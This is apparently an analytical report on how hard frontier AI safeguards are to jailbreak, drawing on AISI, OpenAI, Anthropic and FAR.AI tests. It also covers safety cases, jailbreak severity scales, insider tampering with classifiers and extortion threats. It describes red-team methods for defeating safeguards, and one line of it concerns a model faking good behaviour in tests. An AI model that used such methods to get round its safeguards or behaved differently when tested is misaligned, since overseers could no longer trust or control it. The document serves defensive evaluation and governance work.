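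AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and trying again after OpenAI repaired the weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed as capable as before and could carry out long tasks such as finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block all the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

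AISI's experts had help that an outside attacker wouldn't have. They could read the reasoning of the model that screens requests, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, and saw at once how the classifiers had judged each attempt. In earlier tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI turned off some protections so that AISI could examine parts of the system separately. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses quickly, but an outsider of equal skill would probably need longer than six hours. A disgruntled employee, however, might know as much as AISI did.

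The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies (2025). This is probably the basis for the fortyfold increase in expert effort in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That increase applies only to the best-defended models and to certain kinds of request. Protection also depended heavily on the subject. In one comparison by Davies, jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

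AISI nevertheless broke every system it tested. Davies found only a weak relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted jailbreaks, and attributed the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. This fits FAR.AI's results, in which four leading models released within months of each other had very different levels of protection. Developers can't assume that a more capable model will be safer, but they can fix weak safeguards without waiting for one.

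Expert time is an imperfect measure of how hard safeguards are to break. Six hours doesn't include the years the testers spent learning their trade, or what they had learned from the developer's earlier models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If criminals obtained something similar, the supply of skilled people would matter less than the cost of running the attack.

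### Developers' own trials

Anthropic's trials of its classifiers show how much results can change when more people try to break a safeguard. In the first large trial, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had changed the classifiers to block fewer harmless requests, but anyone relying on the first trial would still have been too confident.

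In January 2026, Anthropic reported on a more efficient set of classifiers. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, and no attack produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attempts were not independent, because people who attack a model repeat themselves, copy each other and refine earlier attempts. They also didn't have the same chance of success, since a skilled tester's last attempt after a week on the problem may be far more promising than the first. The rule of three therefore can't be used to infer a success rate below one in 66,000.

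Fable 5 has a similarly good public record. In the month before its launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, and by 30 June 2026 it knew of no universal jailbreak, although AISI had made early progress towards one. In the system card, published on 9 June, Anthropic called breaking those safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That is different from knowing of no universal jailbreak, because severity depends on more than how many requests a jailbreak unlocks.

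OpenAI used far more computing power on GPT-5.6 than FAR.AI did. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, which would cost over $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none.

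The 10.0% success rate would not have counted as universal in FAR.AI's test, but a criminal who could try hundreds of targets might be satisfied with it. The later rate of zero applies only to that one attack.

OpenAI also reported that, in a deliberately difficult test, its screening system caught 94.8% of dangerous exchanges in biology and 80.6% in hacking. Other safeguards may stop what the screening misses, and ordinary misuse is probably easier to recognise than these examples. Even so, the lower rate for hacking may partly explain why AISI kept finding jailbreaks in that area.

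### Why the results differ

| Test | Attacker | Budget | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | A program and one expert, using fixed attacks | 1,500 attacks per model | 75% of requests in at least one domain | None for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Experts who could adapt | Six hours | Every hacking request that OpenAI supplied | One universal jailbreak |
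| AISI, GPT-5.6 | Experts with inside information | Several rounds, often with success in hours | Universal jailbreaks for hacking | Success in every round |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Automated search | Over 700,000 chip-hours | Share of hacking tasks solved | 10.0% for the best attack, then zero after repairs |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Testers who could adapt | 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | Detailed answers to all eight questions | No attack succeeded on all eight |

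The most important difference between FAR.AI's and AISI's tests is probably whether the attacker could adapt. FAR.AI's attacks resemble those of someone who collects known methods and tries them one after another, an approach that the developers of Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol seem to have blocked. AISI's experts studied how the safeguards responded and designed new attacks.

FAR.AI's minimum cost of $14,200 can also be misleading, because the experts' skill and inside information let them search much more efficiently. At an assumed $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000. The minimum is still correct for the less efficient search method it describes.

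AISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI was still repairing its safeguards, and FAR.AI tested the resulting version, so some of the jailbreaks AISI found may no longer have worked. The tasks also differed. FAR.AI only asked the models for answers in a chat, while AISI had them carry out long sequences of actions. A model might refuse to write a complete attack plan in one answer but help with each small step over several hours.

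Anthropic's result is harder to reconcile with AISI's record of breaking everything it tested. One possible explanation is that an attack had to get detailed answers to all eight questions, so one that succeeded on seven would have counted as a failure. The testers may also have known less about the defences than AISI usually does, or the classifiers may have been very good. To tell which explanation is right, the same experts would need to test each developer's model with the same information, the same amount of time and the same definition of success.

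### Whether safeguards can stop a determined attacker

Eric Rescorla argues that developers can't practically prevent sophisticated misuse. AISI's results support this, since its experts found new jailbreaks after every round of repairs to GPT-5.6. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which Davies found 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker who can't get past Fable's safeguards today may be able to wait for an open-weight model that performs as well.

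Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks difficult, not impossible, and points out that other defences remain after a jailbreak succeeds. Few criminals have the skills of AISI's experts, and many who would spend ten minutes on a jailbreak won't spend seven hours. Each attempt also gives the developer another chance to detect the attacker. OpenAI, for example, can restrict or ban the accounts of users who repeatedly ask for dangerous help. Tests usually leave out the risk of detection, so a real attack may be considerably harder than a test suggests.

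On this evidence, Rescorla is right about skilled and patient attackers, and Anthropic is probably right that better safeguards mean fewer people can succeed. A delay of several months is also valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to find. But much of this benefit depends on other developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others, and in July two of the four leading models were cheap to break.

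Cost is a much weaker deterrent to extortion. Suppose someone spends $14,200 to find a jailbreak and demands $6 million, as in the earlier example. The attempt is worth the money if the developer has more than a 0.24% chance of paying. Even a hundredfold increase in the cost of finding a jailbreak would raise this threshold only to 24%. An extortionist has more reason to worry about being caught, or about getting no money because the developer fixes the weakness first.

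Stronger safeguards can make a jailbreak more useful for extortion, because the attacker's silence is worth more when jailbreaks are rare. A random search costing less than $4,000 turned up 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so an attacker would gain little by offering to keep quiet about one. As an invented example, suppose publication of a jailbreak would cost a developer $50 million, and the attacker will certainly publish if the developer refuses to pay but will keep quiet if it pays. As before, paying also adds $4 million in costs from future attacks. If someone else has a 95% chance of finding and publishing a similar jailbreak anyway, the attacker's silence is worth only $2.5 million, which is less than the $4 million, so the developer should refuse. If that chance is only 10%, silence is worth $45 million, and the payment rule allows up to $41 million.

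Fixing the weakness or taking the model offline would usually still be better than paying, and strong safeguards mean fewer people can make the threat. But a developer whose model does well in these tests should take a credible report of a universal jailbreak more seriously than a developer whose model is easy to break, and should have a plan to fix the weakness quickly.

### No evidence on tampering

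In all of these tests, the testers reach the model through its interface, as a user would, even when they have extra information. The tests don't measure protection against an intruder who can switch off a classifier from inside the company and so doesn't need a jailbreak. Fable's zero in FAR.AI's test, for example, would be the same whether one engineer or five had to approve switching off a classifier.

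As far as is publicly known, the Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI did not test this either. A comparable test of tampering would give authorised testers an ordinary engineer's account and ask them to loosen a classifier without permission. It could measure how long detection and recovery take, which a security rating for safeguards would need.

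## From test results to a judgement of risk

When experts need six hours to jailbreak a model, the developer still has to decide whether that is safe enough. Six hours might deter most people who would misuse the model, or it might add little to the months they already expected to spend. Evaluators have two main tools for this judgement. A safety case gives the argument and evidence that a system's risk is acceptably low, while a severity scale rates a single jailbreak after someone has found it. Their designers had misuse in mind, and both tools are awkward to apply to extortion.

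### The UK's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that a developer:

1. state what its safeguards must achieve, and against whom;
2. list the safeguards it plans to use;
3. collect evidence that they work, such as the results of red-teaming, with outsiders gathering or checking some of it;
4. plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks;
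5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and share the reasoning with outsiders.

The first step is to turn a rule for users into a testable requirement. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model".

The list in the second step can include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time. Two-person approval for changes to a classifier could count as one, but the institute's summary gives only new jailbreaks as an example of how safeguards lose their effect. The summary explicitly excludes protection against model theft.

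The five steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. The institute expected to update them as the field advanced, but the most significant additions in 2026 were severity scales from other organisations.

### A safety case for safeguards

Safety cases come from older industries, and the usual definition is from a British defence standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for AI misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of causing the harm or, if it is, that the developer's protections prevent it.

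*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), works out an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. Three of the team worked at the AI Security Institute. The developer has to show that its model doesn't raise the expected harm from one type of misuse above a threshold, T. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

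| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk in only one way, by helping novices | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities |
| The test requests are like those a novice would make | Experts' judgement |
| The red team is better at evading safeguards than novices are | Members have proven skills, earn large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the company |
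| The model behaves the same in tests as in use | An argument that it is unlikely to fake good behaviour reliably |
| The estimate of harm is cautious | Experts' judgement |
| The developer will correct a dangerous release within a month | The developer's own policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

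The evidence about the red team is the strongest, because an auditor could check how much its members earn and whether they own shares. The evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is much weaker. It is a single sentence about outsiders and doesn't mention employees, although an employee with the right permissions might be able to switch off a classifier more easily than anyone else.

### From attackers' effort to expected harm

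The red team's results form a curve that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests the model fulfilled. The developer tells the testers when it would have banned their accounts and adds to their time the delay a ban would have caused. If it actually banned them, they would waste much of their time opening new accounts. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

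Clymer and colleagues then estimate how many novices would give up. Suppose a novice can usefully make Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes an extra E(r) days. The novice then makes the same progress as without safeguards, only later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_post is the chance with them. To get the expected harm per year, the developer averages the chance of success over the lengths of time novices are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. The model's added risk is this figure minus the expected harm if the model didn't exist.

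As an invented example, suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. A novice who finishes the work has a 20% chance of success, and one who gives up has none. The work takes 60 requests at two per day, and evading the safeguards adds a day per request.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who would persist | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 5% | $10 million |
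| Model without safeguards | 30 | 50% | $100 million |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 10% | $20 million |

With safeguards, the model adds $10 million a year to the expected harm. If T is $15 million, the developer can release it.

The developer in the example releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T, keeps testing the safeguards while people use the model, and acts before the estimate rises above T. Acting could mean repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

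To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example values, the risk took three months to pass T, because novices still needed time to do the work. They warn that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

One unusual safeguard in the example is that the developer offers a bounty for jailbreaks and also buys them on black markets if the price falls to a level that a novice might pay. Buying a jailbreak this way is close to paying an extortionist, since the seller could sell it again. It makes more sense as a way to find and fix the weakness than as a way to buy silence. The price cap also helps, because a developer that never pays more than a novice could afford has no reason to consider a demand for millions.

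### Scales for rating a jailbreak

Besides diffusion, or how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed three more measures of severity:

- **Universality** is whether the jailbreak works for one request, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth** is whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out itself.
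- **Unlocks** refers to how dangerous the resulting help is, from material that is already available to help with severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.

Hayum wants the government to respond faster and more forcefully to more severe jailbreaks. But the proposal doesn't include scores or a way to combine the four measures, so officials would have to decide whether a secret jailbreak that unlocks dangerous capabilities is worse than a widely known one that unlocks minor capabilities.

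A few days later, Anthropic published an early draft of a scoring system for cybersecurity jailbreaks, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. They add up the scores to get a minimum level, which they can raise if, for example, the developer can't repair the weakness soon. SecurityBrief UK reports that a public prompt that disabled safeguards across many kinds of attack would be rated CJS-4.

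A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but the same jailbreak would be a CJS-0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw. The jailbreak behind the Fable 5 shutdown would probably also rate very low, since other models could reproduce the demonstration.

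A developer's own rating might not have satisfied the officials who ordered that shutdown. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and that an industry body such as OWASP should run it. The article's author helped found a competing OWASP project, but the AI companies do have a conflict of interest.

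Resilient Cyber also draws a lesson from CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system can reach, and the US government has stopped using it to set repair deadlines. Similarly, a jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

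A jailbreak that an extortionist has kept secret may score low for availability on Anthropic's scale, which gives low scores to jailbreaks that few people could find. The score rises if the extortionist publishes it. A developer that receives a threat should therefore rate the jailbreak twice, once as it stands and once as it would be after publication.

### Two threats on the same morning

Suppose a developer receives two emails. The first contains a jailbreak that gets the model to help with one kind of prohibited hacking task, and the developer's staff can reproduce it. The sender wants $2 million to keep it secret. The second sender claims to have full control of the model's safeguards and demands $20 million within two days, but offers no evidence.

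| Measure | Narrow jailbreak | Claim of full control |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Low | Very high, if true |
| Depth | Low, since it works only for single answers | Very high, if true |
| Unlocks | Unknown until staff test other models | Everything the model can do, if true |
| Diffusion | Low now, high after publication | Low if only the intruder benefits, high if every user does |
| CJS level | Probably low, or zero if other models can do the same | None, because the scale covers only jailbreaks |
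| Confidence | High | Very low |

The developer should record how severe each threat would be separately from how likely it is to be real, because a single rating would hide the difference between these threats. The US government's six-level scale for cyber incidents, for example, puts both unconfirmed and insignificant incidents at level zero, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. That makes sense for deciding when to call a national emergency, but the developer has to treat an unconfirmed threat differently from a trivial one. With separate ratings, the jailbreak is a confirmed threat of low severity, and the claim of control is an unconfirmed threat of critical severity.

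The developer should first check the sender's claim to control the safeguards. Suppose the developer would lose $3 million if the sender published the jailbreak, and $500 million if the sender really did control the safeguards. Even if staff give the claim of control only a 2% chance of being true, the expected loss from it is $10 million. Checking is also fairly quick. Staff can compare the running safeguards with the approved versions, look for unexplained changes in logs that an intruder couldn't alter, and send the live model test requests that it should block.

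Suppose these checks would reveal real tampering 90% of the time. Of 1,000 claims like this one, 20 would be true, and the checks would miss two of those. They would also find nothing in the 980 false cases. If the checks find nothing, the chance that the claim is true is therefore 2 in 982, or about 0.2%. The expected loss then falls to about $1 million, which makes the jailbreak the more urgent problem.

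The answer depends on how often the checks would reveal tampering. If they caught it only half the time, the expected loss would still be about $5 million. A developer can estimate the detection rate with surprise tampering tests.

A jailbreak can also make a false claim of control look true. The second sender might forward a conversation in which the model answers a dangerous question, as proof that the safeguards are off. But a jailbreak normally affects only the conversation in which someone uses it. If staff send a forbidden request from a new account and the safeguards still block it, the sender hasn't shown that they can change safeguards for other people. An intruder might have loosened the safeguards for a single account, so staff should also check the settings of the account used in the forwarded conversation.

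Staff first need to confirm that the jailbreak works on the current version of the live model. Next, they should test whether small variations unlock other tasks, because a narrow jailbreak may be the first sign of a broad one. They should also test whether other public models can do the same task, since that result largely determines the rating. One team can do this work while another investigates the claim of control.

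Neither demand is worth paying. Even if a real intruder were certain to carry out the threat and payment were certain to prevent it, paying would be worth at most $10 million before the checks. Subtracting the $4 million that future attacks cost in the earlier examples leaves $6 million, well below the $20 million demand. Silence about the jailbreak is worth at most $3 million, less than the $4 million cost of future attacks.

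### What crisis exercises add

A calculation like this assumes that the right people are available and agree on what to do. Crisis exercises test that assumption. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, between 15 and 20 officials played members of their country's Cabinet.

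In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

The officials debated whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem on a larger scale. Acting against FlowGPT's developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. They also had to decide whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. Without technical experts of their own, they had to rely on the developer's possibly biased assessment of its model.

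A developer facing extortion would have even more reason to give officials a biased assessment. It might play down the problem to avoid a shutdown, or exaggerate it to get help from the police. The officials wanted governments to agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and to have their own experts who can evaluate models. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in an earlier RAND exercise in the United States similarly wanted fast technical analysis and a detailed response plan made before the crisis.

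Companies played a larger part in an exercise CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, held on 13 June 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia to practise responding to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud division took part, along with the FBI and the National Security Agency. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that officials from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

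Participants in the first exercise worked on basic questions, such as what counts as an AI security incident and what information companies and the government should share. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), a CISA official said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact at each other's organizations. That could save hours during a real extortion attempt. A second exercise, with operators of critical infrastructure, tested a draft handbook for responding to such incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

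These exercises are better evidence about how organisations coordinate than about how likely an attack is or how well a particular safeguard works. Officials playing a role for an afternoon don't risk their careers or a company's money. The published descriptions also don't mention anyone playing an attacker who makes demands, bluffs and changes tactics. The 2024 exercise predates the models that made AI cyberattacks a pressing concern, so its practical details are mostly of historical interest.

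### Guesses, outdated evidence and opponents who bargain

The calculation in a safety case can look more precise than it is. In the example above, the model passed because an estimated 10% of novices would persist for 90 days. If the true figure were 15%, the expected harm with safeguards would be $30 million, the added risk would be $20 million, and the developer would have to withhold the model. Nobody has data good enough to distinguish 10% from 15%. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the biggest gap in governing AI and cyberattacks is the lack of evidence about actual misuse, since most work has concentrated on assessing models' capabilities before release.

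Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They suggest cautious choices, but warn that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. The model can still show which guesses matter. If a developer finds that its decision depends on how long novices persist, it can look for better evidence of that.

Test results also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an ability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice, which makes thresholds hard to set. Continuous testing helps keep the estimate of a safeguard's strength current, but a model's added risk can still be misleading when the baseline changes. Suppose, in the example, that a free model appeared that let novices finish the work in 90 days without any jailbreak.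 The expected harm without the developer's model would rise from $10 million to $20 million, so that model's added risk would fall to zero even though the public was in more danger.

An attacker who bargains fits the safety case even less well. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year, and that the release of a jailbreak doesn't change this. An extortionist might make a threat just before an important product launch, hold a second jailbreak in reserve, or advertise the first one so that more people try it. The example also covers only novices, but an extortionist may be an expert.

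Even a correct estimate of public harm would leave out part of an extortionist's leverage. A jailbreak like the one behind the Fable 5 shutdown could be worth money to an extortionist even if it left the model well below T.

### Adding tampering and coercion to a safety case

Tampering fits under the example safety case's existing claim that safeguards will stay in place. A developer could replace the sentence about outsiders with narrower, testable claims that no one can loosen a safeguard alone and that staff will notice and reverse an unauthorised change within stated times.

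The best evidence would come from the same surprise tests, run with an ordinary engineer's access. The developer could then add the results to the estimate of harm. In the example, the model adds $90 million a year to expected harm without safeguards and $10 million with them, so each day without safeguards adds about $219,000. Suppose one engineer can switch them off, there is a 40% chance of this happening in a year, and nobody notices for 60 days. Tampering then adds about $5.3 million a year, raising the total to $15.3 million, just above T. If the change needs two people, which lowered the chance to 9% in the earlier example, and staff reverse it in three days, tampering adds only about $60,000 a year.

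This method probably overstates the harm from a short lapse, because novices need weeks to finish their work. It could badly understate the harm from an expert who knows exactly when the safeguards will be off and has prepared an attack for that day. A developer would need a separate estimate for such an attacker.

Coercion affects the claim that the developer will correct a dangerous release within a month, because the attacker might demand that it do nothing. A company that has agreed to leave a weakness alone, or not to tell the government about it, can't honestly rely on its own repair policy. The safety case should therefore include a claim that nobody at the company can make such an agreement. The evidence could be a rule that managers can't pay or stay silent without the board's approval, and a commitment to report every credible demand to an outside authority.

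A demand should also trigger an immediate review, even if the estimated risk hasn't changed, because a month is too long to wait when the attacker has set a two-day deadline. The review could follow the order of checks from the two emails, starting with whether the safeguards on the live model are still the approved ones.

An exercise to test these claims would need someone to play the extortionist, without the other players knowing that person's goal or abilities. The organisers could record how long the company took to verify the threat, whether it told the government, and whether managers tried to get around the rule against secret payments. Repeating the exercise with a bluff, a real jailbreak and real tampering would show whether staff could tell them apart.
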